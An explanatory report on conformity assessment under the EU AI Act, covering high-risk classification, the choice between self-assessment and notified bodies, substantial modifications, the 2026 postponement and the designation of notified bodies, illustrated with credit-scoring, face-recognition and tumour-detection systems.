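# Conformity assessment, harmonised standards and explainability for high-risk AI systems

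## High-risk AI systems and the product-safety model of regulation

Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. European Union law has long required it for toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the requirement to some AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk: a short list of banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and everything else. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment.

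A high-risk AI system is a regulated product, a safety component of one, or a system for a listed sensitive use, such as lending, hiring or policing. Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a loan-scoring model to a bank that runs it, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both.

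### How the EU regulates products

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to write the technical details of products into law. Each directive needed unanimous agreement from national governments, and many took years. In May 1985 the Council of member states' ministers adopted a resolution on a "New Approach" that divided the work. Legislators revised the system in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, which is still the template for most EU product law.

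Under the product-safety model, the law sets only essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve. For example, it requires that a gas boiler not poison the household, but it does not prescribe the burner. European standards bodies supply the technical detail, such as limit values and test methods. Manufacturers may prove compliance in some other way, but if they follow the standards, the law presumes that their products comply.

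The conformity assessment comes next. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, checks the product or has it checked, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU rules, and no public authority issues it. A product that bears the marking can circulate in every member state. National market surveillance authorities then police the market and can demand the file, test samples and order a recall.

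The rigour of the assessment depends on the product. Decision 768/2008/EC gives legislators eight main procedures to choose from, called modules A to H. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation that May, summarise them. Under module A, the manufacturer does the checking alone. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, reserves this module for simple products that pose a low risk to the public. Most of the other modules involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

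### Applying the method to software

The AI Act reuses this sequence almost unchanged. Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements, and a European committee writes the standards. The provider ensures the system is assessed and affixes a CE marking, which is digital if the product is purely digital. Market surveillance authorities then oversee the system once it is on the market.

The product-safety model fits AI imperfectly because classic product law is mostly about injury and damage, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act and lists the risks in its preamble: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.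 Some of these resemble ordinary engineering faults, but bias is harder to identify than a leaking boiler, because an applicant whom a scoring model wrongly rejects may never find out, and people disagree about what a fair error rate would be.

Unlike a lift, software also has no fixed use. The same language model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore classifies a system by its "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This gives providers an incentive to describe their systems vaguely, which the European Commission tries to address in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's marketing promotes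 the excluded use.

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or other party takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

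### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out both routes. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission uses household heating as an example. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when the family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. The 2026 amendment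 added much the same distinction to the Act.

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission considers such a product high-risk under the second condition anyway, because the legislators thought it risky enough to need either outside assessment or a strict standard. The manufacturer keeps its choice of procedure.

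Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply only through each sector's own rules. In 2026 the legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law.

The other route, Annex III, is independent of product law. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the particular uses listed in the annex count. The Commission can add or remove uses by delegated act, under conditions in the Act.

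A system does not fall outside Annex III just because a human makes the final decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission states that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets providers of some Annex III systems opt out of the high-risk classification. At least one of four conditions must hold: the system performs a narrow procedural task; improves the result of work a human has already completed; detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review; or performs a preparatory task. The common idea is that the system does not materially influence the decision.

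The Commission's examples show that it wants the exemption to be narrow. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify. So can software that converts the documents in a visa file to text and puts them in fixed folders, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgement about the case. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a system into modules that look harmless on their own. If their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the modules count as one system.

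The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. Many of the systems listed in Annex III therefore cannot use the exemption, since most scoring of individuals is profiling.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order compliance and can fine the provider if it was trying to circumvent the rules. The party that would bear the cost of a conformity assessment therefore makes the initial decision about whether one is needed, though registration leaves a public record of that decision. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register.

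The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of Article 6.

### Three examples

Three systems will serve as examples throughout.

The first is a credit-scoring model that a bank uses to decide on consumer loans and mortgages. Annex III, point 5(b), covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, whether the output is a number, a ranking or a label. Because the model evaluates a person's economic situation, it performs profiling and cannot qualify for the exemption. The European Commission reads the category as excluding models that score only companies, models for fraud detection, and models that only set prices using somebody else's score. It also excludes models used solely for travel loans, because it does not regard such loans as an essential service.

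The second is a face-recognition system that police use to search recorded camera footage for people in a database of suspects. This is remote biometric identification under point 1(a) of Annex III because the system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only verifies their identity, so it is not high-risk under this point. It becomes high-risk if it also checks the face against a criminal database. The Act prohibits police from using remote biometric identification live in public places, with a few exceptions, and systems that fall under those exceptions are high-risk.

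The third is an AI medical device that marks suspected tumours on CT scans for a radiologist, and it takes the product route. The MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group of national medical-device authorities, treats an AI device as high-risk when it is a medical device or a safety component of one and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The simplest Class I devices need no notified body, so they are not high-risk on this ground. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls in Class IIa or higher, where a notified body must assess it.

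### What providers and deployers must do

The provider's central duties fit in a short table.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Draw up a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date |
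| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Supply instructions, and make outputs clear enough for deployers to interpret and use properly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and maintain it |
| 17 | Quality management system | Keep documented procedures for design, testing, monitoring and correction |

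None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 15, for example, does not specify how many creditworthy applicants a model may reject or how often a face-recognition system may misidentify someone. This is deliberate, because the New Legislative Framework leaves such detail to standards. Until those standards exist, each provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

The provider must also complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance, correct faults and report serious incidents. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form. Since 2026, somewhat larger companies known as "small mid-caps" may do so as well.

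Deployers have fewer obligations than providers. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, make sure that the input data they control suit the system's purpose, keep the logs and tell the provider when something goes wrong. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. In some cases, deployers must explain a decision to the person affected.

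### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The start date therefore moved back by sixteen months for the credit-scoring model and the face-recognition system, and by twelve months for the medical device.

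The legislators postponed the original date because standards were missing, as were many of the national authorities and assessment structures. The European Union argues in the preamble that keeping the date would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably and put effective application at risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

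There is still a reasonable case against the delay. The Act never made standards a precondition of compliance, so their absence made compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. People continue to apply for loans and jobs through systems that nobody has had to assess under the Act. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply, but the Commission says on its overview page that existing legislation is insufficient for the specific problems of AI.

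The more serious objection concerns systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that is on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 preamble gives this exemption a broad reading, under which a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling units of the same type and model with no new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police's face-recognition system, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, but a private bank's scoring model has no such deadline. Postponing the start date by sixteen months therefore also enlarged the set of systems that may never have to comply. The practical effect will depend on what counts as a significant change of design. Banks retrain their scoring models as borrowers and the economy change, so if retraining counted,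 many of them would soon lose the exemption.

According to the consultancy Donawa, the trade association MedTech Europe still wants the AI requirements for medical technologies implemented through device law, with no duplicate conformity assessment. Machinery makers got a similar arrangement in 2026. For medical devices, legislators agreed on a weaker measure. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and the corresponding AI Act duties can then cease to apply.

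## Choosing between self-assessment and outside assessment

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on the market. For most of the systems in Annex III, that is the provider itself. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the text of 2024. Regulation 2026/1744 has since rewritten the part on regulated products. As amended, the article works as a short decision procedure:

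1. If the system falls under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as medical-device law, the provider follows that law's own assessment procedure. This holds even if Annex III also lists the system.
2. If the system appears only in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed area except biometrics, the provider uses internal control. No notified body takes part.
3. If the system is a biometric one under point 1 of Annex III, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The latter are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise the provider must use a notified body.

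Products in Section B never enter this procedure.

### What internal control involves

Under internal control, the provider assesses the system's conformity itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires three checks. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

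The provider then signs the declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, it thereby takes responsibility for compliance and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It does not have to submit the technical documentation to anyone beforehand.

Annex VI does not prescribe a particular test or require the people who check the system to be different from those who built it. A bank's data scientists could write the documentation for a credit-scoring model, read it through and conclude that the model complies. The duty to test comes from other articles, chiefly Article 9 on risk management, so a provider that skipped testing would still break the law. But people outside the company might not notice before the model was used to assess applicants.

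### Biometric systems while standards are missing

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, the sorting of people into categories by biometric data, and emotion recognition. For these systems, Article 43 allows self-assessment only if the provider applies standards, presumably because a detailed standard leaves less to the provider's judgement.

A provider must use a notified body if there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications. It must also use one if it has not applied the harmonised standard in full, or has not applied common specifications that exist. If the Commission has published a standard's reference with a restriction, the provider must also use a notified body, which assesses only the restricted part.

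The one harmonised standard available so far, on quality management, does not allow providers of biometric systems to choose internal control. Article 43(1) refers to standards that a provider uses to demonstrate compliance with the essential requirements, which end at Article 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in a different section of the Act. A company that fully followed the standard would still have no harmonised standard for the accuracy of its face-recognition software or for its training data. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body.

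The rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, so the assessment options for biometric systems depend on which standards are ready by then. The law is unclear if only some are ready, for example if standards exist for risk management and data governance but not for accuracy. For regulated products, Article 43(3) lets a manufacturer do without a notified body only if the standards cover all the essential requirements. Article 43(1), on biometrics, has no such wording, so a provider might argue that applying every existing standard is enough. Requiring full coverage fits the purpose of the rule better, since the provider would otherwise judge accuracy by its own criteria.

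A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead. Article 74(8) lets member states give that role to their data-protection authority. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private certifiers, but the authority that approves a system must also monitor it later, and may be slow to find fault with its own approval.

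The 2026 regulation also made the Commission's AI Office generally responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of a biometric system if a company builds the system on its own general-purpose AI model or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The Office must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and charges the provider.

### AI inside regulated products

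A manufacturer of a Section A product goes through a single procedure. The assessor examines the AI as part of the product assessment, which also covers the AI Act's essential requirements.

Product procedures vary a great deal, though. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, matched the procedures in the Section A laws to the types of product that can use them, and found that each of the EU's standard modules is available for some product. Several involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. For example, a notified body may examine the design or a specimen, and the manufacturer then checks its own production. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI, because a single inspection is inconclusive if a system keeps learning or its behaviour isn't fully predictable. The assessor also needs to know how the company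 deals with unexpected behaviour, and to return later to check whether it does so.

The original Act left this gap open. It added only Annex VII's rules on examining technical documentation and carrying out tests to the product procedures. The Commission's amending proposal of November 2025 added an assessment of the quality management system but dropped the rules on documentation and tests. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, some assessors could then have audited the organisation without examining the AI. The final text, Regulation 2026/1744, keeps the rules on documentation and tests and adds the assessment and periodic surveillance of the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues published their article a week before the regulation appeared and discuss only the proposal, so this part of their criticism is out of date.

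Device law still exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of made-to-order diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. Because outside assessment is not compulsory for this software, it does not count as high-risk on the product route, so the company does not have to meet the essential requirements for high-risk AI or use a notified body.

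Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied AI standards or common specifications that cover all the essential requirements. Until those exist, a toy maker whose toy has an AI safety component must use a notified body. Once they exist, the amended article is unclear about whether a notified body is still needed. It requires an audit of the quality management system under Annex VII, which assigns that audit to a notified body, but it also states that these manufacturers need not involve one.

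### Machinery, overlapping laws and registration

Article 43 no longer covers machinery, because machinery was moved to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

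Some of these products still need outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues note that the machinery law itself requires it for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That phrase may not cover a component whose model the manufacturer freezes before sale.

The regulation also settled that when a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, the Section A law now prevails. For example, Annex III lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and this software can also be a medical device. Annex III alone would lead to internal control, but device law, which usually leads to a notified body, applies instead.

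For some systems, the same rule might remove the need for an outside assessor. A face-recognition terminal with a wireless connection is also radio equipment, and the radio law in Section A lets manufacturers assess compliance with some requirements themselves. On a literal reading, the terminal's manufacturer could follow that procedure and avoid the notified body that Article 43(1) would otherwise require. The legislators probably did not intend this, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

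The regulation deleted two items from the database registration entry of providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption. National authorities can still ask to see the assessment behind the entry.

### The three example systems

The table applies the procedure to the three systems introduced earlier.

| System | While AI standards are incomplete | Once the provider has applied a complete set |
|---|---|---|
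| Credit-scoring model | Internal control | Internal control |
| Police face recognition | Market surveillance authority, acting as notified body | Internal control or the same authority, as the provider chooses |
| Tumour-detection device | Notified body, under device law | Notified body, under device law |

The provider of the credit model may assess itself even if it ignores every standard, though it then loses the legal presumption that its model complies. For the face-recognition system, the assessment route depends on the standards. Once the set is complete, a provider that applies it could supply police forces across Europe without any outside assessment.

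The maker of the tumour-detection device can choose between procedures, but all of them involve a notified body. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, a Class IIb device can go through an assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation, or through an examination of the device type combined with checks on the devices produced. Manufacturers can include the AI Act's quality-management requirements in the system they already run under device law.

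### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Software changes after sale far more often than a lift does. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the legal test for a substantial modification. The change must come after the system went on the market or into service, the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the essential requirements or alter the intended purpose.

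Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. It is also broader than the definition, since it includes any change that "may affect" compliance. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In a new assessment, manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the European Commission's Blue Guide, which Schnurr cites.

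Providers can avoid reassessment by planning changes in advance. The definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use also do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A bank might state that it will retrain its credit model every quarter on the same kinds of data, and release a new version only if accuracy and the gap in approval rates between groups stay within set limits. An update within those limits would need no new assessment. If the bank began using customers' shopping records, it would probably need one.

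This is hard to apply. One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software may become slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. Whether that affects compliance depends on how large a disparity the Act allows, and the Act gives no figure. In one variant, the retailer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through a settings page, which changes who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

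If a system learns continuously, its provider cannot test the version that will be running in six months. The provider can only set limits, monitor the system and intervene when it exceeds them. Copies of the system at different customers may also diverge as they learn from different data.

Changing one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the scores now mean something different from those the alarm program's maker used to validate it, so the alarm program may miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

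Providers also have a reason to write their plans broadly, because a plan that permits almost any retraining removes almost any need for reassessment. A notified body can object to such a plan and also has a role in later changes. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to report any intended change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or supplement its certificate. Under internal control, the provider approves its own plan and decides whether an update exceeds what the plan permits.

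Schnurr recommends that routine updates stay outside the regime, and that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as the EU's medical-device group has done for software. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject. Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series to which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input, and companies like these would gain from a lenient rule. However, Schnurr also suggests reviewing periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Without a safeguard like this, a provider could replace most of a model in steps and never reassess it.

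The definition of substantial modification also matters for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. These systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a bank's old credit model never had an initial conformity assessment, so there is no plan against which to judge its next retraining. The bank might argue that routine retraining was always part of the design. A regulator might answer that retraining can't count as planned if no assessment covered it.

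### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) report a self-assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's facial expressions and the film changes course in response. They used a catalogue of assessment questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

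An earlier attempt had failed and nobody was maintaining the original software, so the researchers rebuilt the model in order to repair it. The rebuilt version chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time. The training images came with no information about age, race or gender, so the researchers could not check for bias. Further tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even spread over four emotions would give 25%. The existing documentation reported accuracy but gave no indication of this low confidence.

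The researchers then built a larger network, added a third set of images and used another program to label the faces by age, race and gender. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The model was 3.6 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. It was right for nearly 70% of white faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces. For people over seventy, accuracy was 46%. The researchers concluded that the system passed on both reliability and fairness.

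The exercise improved the software and found a fault that a reading of the documents had missed. This matters because Annex VI requires the provider to examine its documentation but does not itself require new tests. But the researchers also set their own pass mark. They accepted the poor result for older people because they could find no more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They called the largest racial gap acceptable without stating a limit. They also counted the model's higher confidence as an improvement, although at 79% confidence and 68% accuracy it is now overconfident. An outside assessor might have accepted all this for an art installation, but would at least have had no stake in the result.

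The gain of fourteen points is only approximate because the researchers tested the old and new models on different collections of images. No independent assessor examined the same system, so the study cannot show how lenient self-assessment tends to be. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and that completing it does not amount to a conformity assessment under the Act. The Act would not currently let the provider assess this system without a notified body, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics and the necessary standards are not yet available.

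### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act's preamble justifies internal control partly by product certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk, and describes the narrow role of outside assessment as suited to an initial phase. Certifiers who can test a pressure vessel may not know how to test a hiring model for discrimination, and a compulsory certificate from someone without that expertise would add expense and false reassurance. Useful systems would also reach the market late if every lender, employer and school supplier had to wait for the few qualified assessors.

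Speed also matters after launch. A provider that discovers a bias in its model should correct it quickly, and requiring an outside body to assess each correction would discourage that. The provider also knows its own data and code better than an outside assessor does. It remains accountable under self-assessment, because authorities can demand the technical file and order the system off the market. Jacobs and colleagues add that a CE marking gives no protection against product-liability claims.

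The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the provider profits from a favourable result. Jacobs and three colleagues identify a less obvious weakness: Annex VI requires only a single check of the quality management system. Annex VII requires periodic audits, at which the notified body may test the AI system again. A credit model can become more biased as it learns from the results of its own past decisions, and a check made before launch will not detect that. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets the organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they may be inclined to value such assessments highly, but their point about timing holds regardless. Article 72 obliges every provider to monitor its system after sale, but under internal control no outsider routinely verifies that it does.

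The division between biometrics and everything else is also hard to defend on risk alone. A mistaken rejection for a mortgage or a job can harm a person at least as much as a misread facial expression. The scarcity of assessors explains why legislators kept the compulsory group small, but not why a biometric provider that disregards the standards must go to a notified body while other providers that do the same face no outside check. Extending the biometric rule to credit and hiring would reward companies that follow the standards, since they could still assess themselves, and would reserve the scarce assessors for those that do not.

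The Commission can change this division without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it bring systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III under Annex VII "or parts thereof", so it could, for example, require a notified body to examine a credit model's documentation but not to carry out regular audits. The European Parliament or the Council can block such a measure within three months, or six if they extend the period. Before acting, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on how well internal control works will be slow to arrive, because the rules do not apply yet and a provider that assesses itself has to send its technical file to the authorities only if they ask. The Commission will have to rely largely on incident reports, complaints and the files that national authorities choose to inspect.

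## Notified bodies and what third-party testing shows

Most notified bodies are private companies that certify lifts, boilers or medical devices for a fee. They are called "notified" because a member state completes their appointment by notifying the European Commission and the other member states that they may carry out certain assessments. A company's certificate has no legal effect under the AI Act unless the company has this status.

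### Designation and supervision

Each member state needs a notifying authority to examine applicants, designate them and monitor them afterwards. The European Union's *Article 28 Notifying authorities* (2024) lets a state have its national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, do the examining and monitoring. A notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the official who decides on an application can't be the one who examined it.

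Applicants usually submit an accreditation certificate. It is optional, but under the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), the Commission and other states have two weeks to object to an accredited body, compared with two months for one that relies on other evidence. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association considers competence in auditing management systems insufficient because the work includes examining technical documentation.

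The European Union's *Recital 126* (2024) mentions independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interest and cybersecurity as requirements for notified bodies. Article 31 sets out the details, and the 2026 amendment left it unchanged (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use the systems they assess, and the body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must have permanent access to staff who understand the relevant type of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract work if the client agrees, but it must have enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's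 work.

Since July 2026, codes have defined the scope of each designation. According to the preamble to the EU's amending regulation, one group of codes refers to product laws, another to biometric systems and a third to the underlying AI technology. A company with expertise in voice analysis therefore doesn't automatically get permission to assess face recognition.

The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts. The European Union's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024) requires each body to tell its notifying authority which certificates it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws. The body must also tell other notified bodies about refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to get a certificate from one of them.

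The 2026 amendment allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that their existing designation included a check of their independence and expertise against parts of Article 31. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this permission lasts eighteen months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin, but the article gives no end date. A body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 may not know whether it can issue certificates.

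### An Annex VII assessment, step by step

Suppose a company sells face recognition to stadium operators and must use a notified body. It submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the product's technical documentation. It also declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body.

The assessor begins with the company's quality management system. Article 17 lists thirteen things it must cover, including design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. The assessor decides whether the company's procedures satisfy the article and gives reasons. If the company later wants to change the approved procedures or extend them to another AI system, it must tell the assessor first.

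Next, the assessor examines the technical file. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if need be. This lets it check, for example, whether a company that claims to have tested its software on people of all ages had enough photographs of elderly people.

The notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the annex requires it to run adequate tests itself. But the notified body decides whether it is satisfied, so one that has little AI expertise or wants to avoid a dispute can complete an assessment without running any tests.

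An assessor can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying compliance, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. This access is subject to the law on trade secrets. Many tests don't require it. For example, the assessor can measure how often facial recognition software confuses two faces by feeding it images and recording the answers. But searching for hidden triggers, or for the inputs most likely to make the model fail, is much more effective with access to the parameters. For those tests, the strict condition may delay the assessor or lead it to accept weaker evidence.

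If the system passes, the body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and any conditions. The certificate is valid for at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for AI in a regulated product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body refuses a certificate because the training data fail the requirements, it must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

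The assessor then keeps the provider under surveillance through periodic audits, which may include new tests. The provider must let the assessor into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system. The annex, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, sets no interval between audits and does not require any to be unannounced.

The annex also does not prescribe a test method. The *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, refers to a European framework standard for AI conformity assessment that was still in development. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap by breaking the law down into eleven requirements and matching each with things an assessor could check. It distinguishes controls, which check procedures and safeguards, from tests,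 which measure how a system behaves.

Five of their seven methods for technical robustness are tests, while all seven for human oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm that an operator can override the system and that a log records what happened, but would not measure whether operators notice the system's mistakes. One could measure this by giving stadium guards a set of matches that includes deliberate errors and counting how many of the errors they reject. Several of the robustness tests are also indirect, since the assessor would rely on the company's work when checking whether it has attacked its own system or exposed it to extreme loads. The mapping is only a proposal, and they accept that the requirements could be divided up in other ways, but it suggests that much of a "third-party test" can consist of reading documents.

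AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, will be harder still. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, a notified body would have to refuse such an agent a certificate.

### When a public authority is the assessor

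A market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place in some cases, such as police face recognition. Zenner notes in *AIA Responsibilities of the MS* (2024) that the member state must then make sure the authority can do this work. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the assessor for EU institutions.

These assessors face secrecy rules that a private certifier would not. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on the force's premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may see it. The police may also start using a system before anyone has assessed it in urgent cases, provided that they request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

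### No designated bodies yet

The AI Act had no notified bodies in early 2026, and there is no sign that any member state had designated one by the start of December. Two companies have come close. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, announced on 24 March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation for biometric systems. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced accreditation from the same council and called itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act.

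Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described DEKRA as officially authorised to carry out assessments, but accreditation is only evidence of competence. A member state still has to designate the company, and neither announcement mentions a designation.

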